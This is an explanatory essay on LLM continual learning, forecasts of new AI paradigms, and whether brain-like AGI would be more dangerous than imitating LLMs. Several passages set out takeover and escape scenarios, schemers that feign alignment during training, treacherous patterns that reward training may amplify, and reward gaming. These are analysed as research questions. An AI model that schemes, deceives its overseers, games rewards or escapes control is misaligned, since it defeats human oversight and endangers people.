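The critic also expects reinforcement learning to help. On long tasks, it rewards whatever notes lead to success, so a model could learn to explain ideas by analogy with what it already knows, write several versions of an explanation, and notice when one hasn't helped. This might be messy and very inefficient, but humans developed linear algebra that way too.

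The critic also argues that automating AI research may not require learning of this depth, because statistics, computer science and deep learning already have well-developed concepts that LLMs know from training. Byrnes says something similar about programming. Someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining familiar pieces, without learning anything new. He gives this as a reason not to treat success on long tasks as evidence of learning, but it also means that AI can do a great deal without learning. For takeover, this may be the most important of the replies, because an LLM could help discover a better learning algorithm without having one itself.

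### The nearest experiments

Byrnes and his critic both expect the models of early 2026 to fail, so a failure by a small or old model wouldn't show which of them is right. Byrnes thinks an LLM would fail even with the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to invent the subject. His critic thinks a near-future model could plausibly succeed after more scaling and reinforcement learning.

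When Byrnes described the experiment, he said nobody had run it. The closest substitute came in August. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five billion weights on 88 billion tokens of text suitable for American elementary schools, which children leave at about 11. Filters removed more advanced facts, vocabulary and notation. On eighth-grade mathematics, the model solved fewer than half as many problems as a matching model trained on unfiltered text, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The researchers then showed the first model three worked solutions for each type of problem, and in another test gave it explanations. Neither helped with material beyond elementary school.

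Reinforcement learning on problems from all grades helped only a little, but it helped the twin much more. This complicates the support for Byrnes, since reinforcement learning does change the weights. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when a model hardly ever succeeds. Three worked examples are also far less material than a textbook, and Li and colleagues caution that learning from the context window may be weaker in models of this size than in leading models.

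*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, in which small language models learned arithmetic without the number zero. They were taught sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models could then do sums involving zero, nor could two larger ones with a billion weights. But when the researchers included 64 examples with zero among 10,000 training problems, a model that had also learned English got more than 60% right, and 1,024 examples raised this above 90%. Learning English first roughly halved the number of examples needed. The networks could not work out the concept of zero on their own but learned it quickly through changes to their weights, as Byrnes would expect. But they had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't test his critic's claims about written reasoning.

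Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came closer to giving a model a new subject. They trained models of various sizes on English text from before 1931, then showed them examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Even with 100 tries at each problem, the only correct programs the models produced were one line long or slight changes to an example. In the best case, a model shown a program for encoding a cipher wrote one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The success rate rose slowly but steadily with model size, which gives the critic some encouragement. The filtering of later text was imperfect, since the largest model, with 13 billion weights, had learned about the United Nations.

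*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. An AI would receive only what was known before 1911 and have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

On balance, these results support Byrnes's view for small models that do little reasoning. His critic's prediction is about large models trained to reason at length, and testing it properly would require training a leading model from scratch on filtered text.

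### Why changing the weights is difficult

The obvious alternative to notes is to update the weights while the model is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge. Suppose a tiny network has three weights, u, v and w, all equal to 1. Its answer to question A is u + v, and its answer to question B is v + w. Both answers are 2, which is right for A, but the right answer to B is now 4. Training on B alone raises v and w to 2:

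B = 2 + 2 = 4

A = 1 + 2 = 3

The network has learned the answer to B but lost the answer to A, because both depend on v. Training on both questions together could find weights that work for both, such as u = 1, v = 1 and w = 3. Developers do this on a large scale when they mix old data with new. But an agent in the middle of a job doesn't have its original training data, and a day's work provides very little new data.

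### Notes, and a new model every few months

Today's systems mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how far this might go. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. If the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and ten tasks a day each add 1,000 tokens of memories, then the space lasts

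500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits and compresses the notes. To train this skill, the proposal has one copy of the model write notes and other copies use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. The essay's author had not tested this scheme.

Writing good notes is hard because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself won't know. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, which suggests that a lot can get lost. *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model. But if the time between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, this arrangement would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

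### Networks that write weight updates

A faster method is to have a second network write the changes. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + α·B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the long, thin matrices A and B contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer. The factor α sets the strength of the correction. Developers normally find A and B through training. In Doc-to-LoRA, a separate network processes a document once and outputs them.

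To train that network, the researchers compared two copies of an LLM, one given the document and the other only the correction. They adjusted the network until the second copy's answers resembled the first's. The trained network could then process a new document in less than a second, while ordinary training on a document took more than 100 seconds. On a standard reading test, a model with two billion weights scored 82.5% as well with the correction as it did with the text. It could also recall a number hidden in a document of up to 40,000 tokens almost perfectly, although its context window held only 8,000.

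This gets information into the weights quickly, but Byrnes doesn't count it as the learning he has in mind. The training method helps explain why, since the second copy learns to answer as the first copy does after reading the document. If the first copy can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, the second can't learn to understand it from the first copy's answers. Updating the weights after each chapter might solve this problem if the model understood enough of each chapter to make the next one easier.

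### Redesigning the network

Google researchers have tried building the ability to keep learning into the network itself. In their Titans design, a small memory module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new information while slow ones preserve what the model has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

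HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in the real world. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that HOPE was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, HOPE's lead researcher, also doubted it would be enough.

Sutton's group has concentrated on a less familiar problem, loss of plasticity. A network that trains for long enough on changing tasks gradually becomes worse at learning new ones. Continual backpropagation addresses this by adding a step to ordinary training. The step tracks how much each unit contributes and regularly replaces a few of the least useful with new, randomly initialized ones, so that part of the network can always learn.

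In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton claims that the ideas behind this method also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That goes further than the method supports, because replacing idle units keeps a network able to learn, but ordinary training can still overwrite the useful ones, as it did with v in the example. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

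### Eight methods on the same tasks

Researchers usually test each method in its own way, which makes the results hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. One sequence followed monthly changes to facts on Wikipedia. In another, the model used company reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether share prices would rise over the following 30 days. Without further training, it did no better than chance on this task.

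| Method | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt (GEPA) | Learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones | Got worse at predicting later years |
| Training on new data while staying close to the previous version's answers (SDFT) | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Accuracy on later years rose to about 62% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Improved slightly and kept its other knowledge | Got worse on both past and later years |
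| Compressing documents into an add-on (Cartridges) | Changed little | Stayed at about 55–58% |

No method did well at everything. Keeping the model close to its earlier answers helped when the useful pattern lasted for years and hurt when the facts had changed. Reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, because share prices reward bad reasoning almost as often as good reasoning. In a test that moved from tool use to finance and then biology, rewriting the model's prompt sharply raised its finance score, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the switch to biology.

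The researchers also had agents carry out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, notes from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model, Qwen3-8B, on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. Because it needed a stronger agent's examples, this falls short of learning without preparation. Qwen3-8B is also far weaker than the leading models, which may use notes much better.

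### What the laboratories expected of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 it "gets solved in a satisfying way". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers away from solving it. Others doubted it mattered so much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected simply scaling up today's systems to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

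Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how the field has widened its definition from changing the weights in a separate training stage to also storing information in the software around the model. By the wider definition, there has been a lot of progress, and agents can now use their notes to keep a software project going for days. But as 2026 ends, the weights of the leading public models still normally stay fixed during use, and these models don't meet the strict standard of learning throughout one uninterrupted life.

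An AI that had escaped human control could take its notes with it, but would have to train its own successors to gain deeper skills. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader cited a new mathematics system as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. Even if he is right, an AI with enough stolen chips could retrain itself in programming and hacking, where a computer can check each attempt, but it would have no such check when learning to govern people who wanted their power back.

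## How suddenly a new kind of AI could be found, and by whom

If LLMs can't gain deep new skills after training, an AI capable of takeover may require a better learning algorithm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that such an algorithm could easily be found soon. He therefore rejects the conclusion, common among people who believe a new algorithm is needed, that the danger is too distant to worry about.

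### Guessing a date from the last advance

Alexander estimates the time until the next big advance in AI using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was 16, so his central guess is nine more years until another advance as big as the transformer, and 16 until one as big as deep learning.

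The rule follows from assuming that the present is an ordinary moment in the gap, no more likely to fall near its start than near its end. Suppose the last advance came T years ago and the next will come R years from now. The share of the gap that is already over is T/(T + R), and it could equally well be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if this share is at least T/(T + t), so

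P(next advance within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The chance reaches 25% when t is a third of T. Alexander puts this at three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. He points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take about as long.

| Last advance of the size needed | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
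|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of milestone. LeCun thinks the field went wrong with LLMs, so he should use the transformer row. For someone who thinks it went wrong with the layered networks of the 1960s, the chance reaches 25% only after 20 years. The right-hand column shows that the wait could also be long. The formula gives a 25% chance of another transformer by 2029, but also a 10% chance that none will come before 2107.

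History isn't really a test of the rule, because the rule's 25% forecast fits gaps between events of any kind as a matter of arithmetic. A prediction that the next big advance will come within a third of the time since the last one is right during the last quarter of the gap, however long the gap is. Between 1967 and 2010, that prediction would have been wrong until about 1999 and right from then on. In the seven years between deep learning and the transformer, it would have become right in 2015.

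The assumption that the present is an ordinary moment is also doubtful, because people are asking about the next paradigm during a boom that the last one set off. Booms tend to follow soon after discoveries, which would put 2026 early in the gap between paradigms and lengthen the expected wait. But booms also fund a lot of research, which would shorten it.

Finally, the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs, or may not be enough. Demis Hassabis said in January that AGI would probably take "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. If advances arrive at random, at a steady rate that nobody knows, the chance of at least two within t years is

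(t/(T + t))²

For advances as big as the transformer, this reaches 25% after nine years instead of three. Alexander's argument therefore works best for people who think exactly one idea is missing.

### More researchers and harder problems

Alexander argues that big advances in a field come at roughly constant intervals. Later discoveries are usually harder, but fields also attract more people over time, and the two effects tend to cancel out. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI will soon add to their efforts, he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on how long the next big advance will take.

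The next advance could come sooner if its likelihood depends on the total amount of research since the last one, rather than on the time that has passed. If the number of researchers has doubled every three years since 2017, more than half of that research took place in the last three years, and the time until there is a 25% chance of another advance would fall from three years to about 13 months.

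One could also assume that discoveries keep pace with "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates how fast this grows by multiplying three yearly trends: computing per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times). The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. On this assumption, the 25% point would be less than seven weeks away. But by the same reasoning, the chance of getting from 2018 to 2026 without another discovery as big as the transformer would have been about one in a hundred million, so computing power alone evidently doesn't produce ideas of this size.

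Extra researchers also help only if they are looking for a new kind of AI. Alexander expects the leading companies to stick with LLMs while LLMs keep improving. If they do, much of the growth he cites is in people improving LLMs, and the number looking for a replacement may have grown far less. In that case, Lindy's law is not clearly an upper limit.

He answers that the companies would change course quickly if LLMs stopped improving. He imagines a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have "lying around", and then progress resuming where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to the computing power they now have.

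Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts when the current approach reaches its limits. They distinguish these from "evolutions" of today's systems, such as continual learning or unlimited context, which a large community is already working on with the strongest models. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new training procedure, or hardware that imitates the brain's electrical spikes. They consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. Alexander's percentages don't really contradict this, since they are what the formula gives someone who knows only the date of the last advance. They are too weak to support a forecast, but they are a good reason to doubt anyone who feels sure that the wait will be long.

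### Whether big advances come without warning

Even a short wait would be less dangerous if the new kind of AI improved gradually in public. Christiano has long argued that it would, because a profitable technology usually follows a slightly worse version that somebody is already selling. A much more powerful kind of AI should therefore follow a somewhat more powerful one. He expected AI's effects to build up visibly, with the world economy doubling over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it ever doubled in one.

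Developers could also copy and speed up an AI before it reaches human level. If that is a cheap way to make the system more useful, they will do it early to compensate for its weaknesses. Thousands of fast copies of a mediocre brain-like AI might be worth a lot of money, and would attract attention long before a brilliant one existed.

Byrnes accepts in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, "arguably", the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades. But the new bat wasn't a huge improvement, and few people had been looking for one, while thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better AI.

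The nuclear chain reaction is a closer match. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.99, one split leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.01, one split leads to more than 20,000 in the thousandth generation alone. Engineers can therefore improve their materials a little at a time, see nothing remarkable, and then suddenly get a reaction that grows by itself.

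Nuclear fission was also discovered later than it could have been. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence of splitting only in December 1938, and physicists soon explained it. Experts had missed an important fact for four years despite having the evidence, which is the kind of oversight Byrnes has in mind. The development that followed fits his account less well. He expects his new method to take at most 30 person-years to go from impressive to superintelligent, but Fermi's team needed four more years to build a self-sustaining reactor, and the bomb came in 1945, after a project that employed more than 100,000 people.

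AI Impacts searched the history of technology more systematically and found ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. It found another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. Large jumps do happen, but these counts don't show how often a new technology brings one, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

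A technology can improve suddenly on one measure without improving suddenly on the one that matters most. The atomic bomb was a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram, but about 300 ordinary bombers had done similar damage to Tokyo five months before one bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Likewise, a new learning algorithm could be a thousand times more efficient than an LLM and at first do only what LLMs already do with a thousand times as much computing. That would give people some warning, unless the new method could quickly be improved beyond that level, as nuclear weapons were within a decade.

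The record within AI mostly supports Christiano. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the best image recognition of 2012 has since fallen about threefold a year, which over nine years would be a factor of nearly 20,000. Most of this came from many small changes, and only a little from breakthroughs like the transformer. However, these figures cover only methods that researchers pursued, so we can't tell from them how much better an untried method might be.

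### The price of a human lifetime of learning

A researcher with the right idea may still need a lot of computing power to find out that it is right. Earlier generations of AI researchers didn't have it. But the price is falling: by the estimate of one of Byrnes's readers, 3 × 10²³ FLOP will go from $200,000 in 2025 to $30,000 in 2030. A brain would do this much calculation in 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds) at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second:

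3 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The predicted fall in price works out to a factor of 1.46 a year, almost the same as the hardware trend of 1.5 that Genewein and colleagues give. The estimate therefore depends only on chips getting cheaper at the usual rate, not on better algorithms.

OpenAI used about this much computation to train GPT-3 in 2020, so large companies have been able to afford a human lifetime of learning for at least six years. Smaller organizations increasingly can too. A research group with $6 million to spend on computing could have paid for 30 such runs at the 2025 price, and could pay for 200 in 2030. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need less computation, around 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have cost roughly $13,000 in 2025.

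Cheap experiments make a discovery more likely, but researchers still need to work out what to try. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm by testing variations on an immense number of animals. Trying a million designs at full size would cost $30 billion at 2030 prices. Researchers could rule out most bad designs at a much smaller scale, but only if good ones look promising when small. Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm will look unimpressive until it is nearly complete.

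### Who is looking

Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their methods and code. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. If he is right, huge data centres would do little to help a company find the algorithm or stop others from using it.

Hassabis disagrees about what the final system will contain. He isn't sure that scaling up existing ideas will be enough, but he is sure that large foundation models, the class that includes LLMs, will be a key component of AGI. If he is right, a small group with a brilliant idea would still need a strong LLM to combine it with, which would give a few companies a large advantage, though open models might narrow it. Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that his laboratory has enough researchers to pursue both scaling and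 new breakthroughs "with maximum force". This conflicts with Alexander's claim that the leading companies will leave new paradigms alone until LLMs stop improving.

The search outside those companies is also no longer obscure. LeCun's start-up has raised more than a billion dollars, and Silver and Sutton each have a company. They publish much of their work and want attention for it, so a breakthrough from one of them would probably be less surprising than one from an unknown group. Byrnes, however, thinks the answer lies in the cortex, and none of them is mainly trying to reverse-engineer it.

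### Whether AI will find its own successor

An AI might also make the discovery. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from the DeepMind Institute, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new paradigms, better coordination between many agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that leads to better AI. Progress on one route can help with the others. Because all four start from AGI, a new paradigm found this way would come after machines that can do research as well as people, and those machines could help find it.

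Researchers broadly agree that today's systems lack something. They disagree about whether developing existing architectures further could supply it or a fundamentally new approach is needed, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of the essay.

In their longer report, Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can improve AI. It can change the design, meaning the code, the training procedure or the chips. It can produce data that later systems learn from, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman by playing against itself with a fixed design. Many AIs can also specialise and divide the work between them. Only a change in design would count as a new paradigm, so AI could improve AI a great deal without finding one. In humans, genes change slowly and most recent progress has come through culture. An AI could change its design much faster, because the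 design is a set of files.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress can accelerate sharply. Suppose research speed doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, the speed becomes infinite after two years. In reality something would run out first, such as chips, electricity or good ideas, and growth would slow. Nobody knows when that would happen. Genewein and colleagues think the automation of AI research has only just begun.

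AI's help has already made a measurable difference at Anthropic, where METR's staff thought it was the main reason that models were improving about twice as fast. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a series of lectures from November, Christiano predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

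In 2025, Byrnes thought LLMs would probably help people find a new AI paradigm, but only as research tools like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He didn't think they would become good enough to work as independent researchers.

That comparison already looks too conservative. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in training a neural network. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Most experts had believed this long-standing hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Finding a successor would be more like these two results than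 like proving a theorem, because in both cases the AI found a better algorithm.

If AI makes the discovery, the company with the strongest models and the most computing power to run them is most likely to be behind it, rather than a small, obscure group. This advantage might not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a search that cost $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The leading companies would have much stronger models by then, but a group repeating the original search would not need them.

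### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who think a powerful and simple algorithm would already have been found. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He imagined someone objecting that billions of dollars would surely have produced a proof, and replied that they might or might not have. He also argued that a proof that is hard to find need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant afterwards.

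Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof after working with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed within a day that it was correct.

Alpöge describes the work in his announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge began with a simplified problem in which two different ideas worked well together, and steered the project towards a setting where the same combination might work for the prime numbers. Mathematicians proved a related theorem long ago by counting how many times over a function equals zero at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count. Claude proposed a long chain of transformations called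 theta lifts, each of which would do part of that job, and suggested that a sum of length X would need a chain of length √X. Alpöge says this was one of dozens of such moments, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics, and that no human yet fully understands the proof. This is very different from what Google or PyTorch does for a researcher. Alpöge still chose the approach, so the case shows that an AI can supply many of the ideas in a major discovery, but not whether it would have found the right direction alone.

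It is less clear whether the proof is simple, as Byrnes suggested it might be, and this cannot be confirmed until mathematicians have digested it. A formal proof spells out for a computer much that mathematicians would leave unsaid, so the 17 million lines could contain a much shorter argument. Alpöge was surprised by how much mathematics the proof needed, but expects others to simplify it massively. An earlier AI result offers some support for Byrnes. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that this proof used many things people "had toyed with" but not put together. His first impression of the full proof, however, was that it was completely different.

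The order of events partly supports both sides of the debate about suddenness. A weaker result did come first, as Christiano would expect, but only by about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters were still predicting it for 2035. Even if a weaker version comes before a stronger one, the warning may be very short.

It is harder to say whether the same methods could find a new learning algorithm. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that they should work for anything one can definitely test, which includes making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models. But it also says this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

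Developers can easily test a learning algorithm by running it and seeing what it learns. But an algorithm with one part missing may perform as badly as a worthless one, so an AI searching for the complete version might get little sign that it was close. Lean, by contrast, can confirm each step of a proof separately. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, a Romanian summary of Genewein's essay, similarly reports that self-improvement can stall when the methods for evaluating it aren't reliable.

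The Riemann hypothesis also came with an exact statement of what to prove, unlike another of Byrnes's examples, the study of cause and effect. He says people were confused about the subject for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Much of the difficulty was in working out how to state the questions, so no one could have entered them into Lean beforehand. If the missing idea in AI is of this kind, the CRUX project is a better test of whether AI could find it. Agents in that project were given open research questions in ordinary language and made no substantial progress on them.

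## Whether a new kind of AI would be more dangerous than today's

A successor to LLMs could be safer than they are. LeCun aims to achieve this with guardrails, and Bengio with a Scientist AI that has no goals. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be far more dangerous than LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the second half of his 2025 argument, he predicts that it will lie to people, exploit them and not care whether they live or die, unless somebody finds a way to prevent this first. He doesn't say the same of the LLMs of that time and, like most alignment researchers, found it implausible that their friendliness hid a plot.

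Byrnes explains the difference by where each kind of AI gets its abilities. A machine that acted at random would almost never write a working program, so one that does must have some way of finding the right actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), from February 2026, he argues that a machine can do this in practice only by copying what skilled people do or by searching for actions that achieve its goals.

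### Copying people or using them

If a text in the training data contains an apology, pretraining makes the network more likely to write an apology in a similar place. What a person did directly becomes something the network does. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Hearing a word sends signals in from the ears, while saying it requires commands to the mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to turn one into the other. People imitate each other only when something makes them want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does it.

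An LLM that copies human behaviour also picks up human-like desires and habits, because these produced the behaviour. Most people who write kindly aren't waiting for a chance to betray the reader, so an LLM that copies their kindness mostly stays kind when the situation changes.

A learner that has only a reward to guide it gets none of this. Byrnes imagines it watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but this gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. It may also work out what Ahmed wants and believes, but it can do that without caring about him, as hunters do with the animals they are about to kill. It treats Ahmed as a complicated part of its surroundings. It will cooperate with him in the 95% of situations where that gets it what it wants, but this is no evidence of what it will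 do in the other 5%.

### How much of an LLM's ability is copied

Byrnes says that 99% of the explanation for an LLM's competent behaviour is that people would do the same in similar circumstances. He supports this with a "somewhat-made-up" example, in which a model tries to prove something difficult. One can convert his figures into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

bits gained = log₂(new chance ÷ old chance)

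| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, a little less than the 99% he states. The exact share doesn't mean much because it depends mostly on the first row, which is a guess. If the untrained network's chance were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, pretraining's share would be 99.5%, even though the finished model would be the same.

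A small share of the bits can also change behaviour a lot. The last two stages add only 8.2 bits, but that makes a behaviour 300 times as likely, so something the model did once in 1,000 attempts becomes something it does nearly a third of the time. In the example, the behaviour is writing a correct proof, but it could equally be cheating, which pretraining also copies from people. So even if nearly all of an LLM's ability comes from people, later training can still strongly influence which human habits the model shows.

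Byrnes makes a similar point with pie charts that have no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose pretraining leaves 1,000 patterns of behaviour, of which 600 are rude or incoherent, 396 are reliably kind, and 4 are kind only until betrayal is advantageous. People who judge the model's answers can't distinguish the two sorts of kindness, so training on their preferences removes the rude or incoherent patterns but leaves the ratio of reliable to treacherous ones at 99 to 1. Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever succeeds. If it favoured the treacherous patterns by a factor of 50, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real factor, but Byrnes noted in 2025 that heavy users were already complaining that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones.

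### The case that imitators are safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) makes the most careful argument that the part of AI training that copies people is harmless. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did these things would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training an imitator harder makes it more like a person, and so less likely to behave this way.

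Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, several of which involve a part of the imitator that has its own goal. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, so it may contain a part that aims at accurate predictions and would take over the world's computers to make better ones. They reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. It may know a lot about the outside world, but it has no reason to think its choices could change anything there.

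Another objection, adapted from an argument by Hubinger and colleagues, is that part of a network might be a schemer, which has its own goal, imitates people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, and pursues that goal after release. But the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the schemer's only useful job would be to approve that part's answer every time, and as Cohen and Hutter put it, "a rock could do that." Training adjusts any weight that could help the predictions, so it would gradually repurpose the schemer's weights to improve them. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how developers build the network.

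Yudkowsky also argued that anything able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might plan a takeover. Cohen and Hutter point out that working out which emails would get a computer built is different from sending them. David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn the rule "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a person would", because the first is simpler. But the simpler rule fits the training data badly, since nobody in the data took over the world to make sure a job got finished.

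The remaining two objections are stranger. Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author it imitates wouldn't know how to take over the real world. Christiano thought a powerful predictor might give weight to the theory that distant intelligent beings are producing its data and will insert a few well-timed errors to seize control of our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler theory explains the same data without the beings.

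These replies are convincing for a faithful imitation of one ordinary person, but less convincing for a company that runs a million fast copies of that person. Together, the copies could do things no human has ever done, even if each one were a faithful imitation. People have also seized whole countries, and an AI that imitated those people could do serious harm well short of extinction. And LLMs don't always behave as a person would in unusual situations. Byrnes mentions the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and notes that much of the training data is fiction.

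Cohen and Hutter are reassuring about imitators, but they think reinforcement learning agents trained to be as competent as possible over long periods could plausibly cause human extinction. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators. Today's LLMs fall between the two, because developers train them first to imitate human writing and then to succeed at tasks.

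### Rewards that miss the point

A reward learner can also go wrong through specification gaming, which Anthropic describes as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. In one well-known case, a program called PlayFun paused a game of Tetris indefinitely, which was a good move under its rule because a paused game is never lost.

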